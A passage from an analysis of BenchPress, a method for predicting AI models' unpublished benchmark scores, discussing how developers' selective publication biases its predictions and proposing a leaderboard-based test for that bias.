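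A more serious limit is that all the hidden scores had been published. In the earlier example, the developer publishes only results that beat expectations. Suppose a method accounts exactly for everything about the AI model and the benchmarks except the fit between them, which has a standard deviation of 5 points. Trained on the published scores, it predicts 4 points above the AI model's true level. When it is tested on a few hidden published scores, its predictions are right on average, with a median error of 2.2 points. For the scores that the developer never published, every prediction is too high and the median error is 7.4 points. Hiding more of the published scores would not reveal these larger errors.

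Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the gaps in their matrix are not random, and say that BenchPress extrapolates from the public record, so its predictions may differ from the results of controlled tests. They also applied it to scores from HELM, a leaderboard whose organisers at Stanford University run the tests themselves. The median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median. Selective publication therefore doesn't fully explain the shared structure, but the HELM result provides no information about the scores that developers left out.

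Leaderboards of this kind would allow a more direct test. An analyst could estimate the decomposition from the leaderboard's scores alone and calculate how much better or worse than predicted each model did on each benchmark. The analyst could then compare the average difference on the benchmarks that the developer included in its own announcement with the average on those it left out. If developers choose benchmarks without regard to fit, the two averages should be about equal. If they publish only the half with the better fit, and fit has a standard deviation of 5 points, the averages should be about 8 points apart.
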